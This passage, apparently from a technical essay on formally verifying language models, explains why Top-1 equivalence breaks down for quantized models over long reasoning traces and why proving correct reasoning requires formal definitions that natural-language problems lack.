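How a model generates a trace is a separate problem. In principle, Top-1 equivalence would solve it for greedy decoding, because two models that always choose the same next token after the same text will generate the same trace from the same prompt. But ordinary quantized models are not Top-1 equivalent to their originals, since even 8-bit rounding changes roughly one token in a hundred. After the first change, the two models have different input texts, so a proof that they behave alike on the same text no longer applies.

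A guarantee that covers only confident choices, like the one for particle classifiers, might hold for many digits in a calculation. It would not cover the many points in a long trace where the model is almost equally likely to write "So" or "Wait". With sampling, even proven limits on the difference at each token add up over the trace until they allow any change in accuracy.

Proving that a model reasons correctly, and not just that it reasons like another model, also requires a formal definition of correct reasoning. For finding the largest of four numbers, the definition fits on one line. For the baker's problem, the right answer could be defined as trays × rolls − sold. But a proof about the model would have to cover every way of asking the question in English, and no formal definition specifies which sentences ask it. The proof would need a correct translation of every problem in advance,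 while a checker can work with a translation of one problem at a time.

Equivalence avoids this requirement because the original model, mistakes included, takes the place of the definition.
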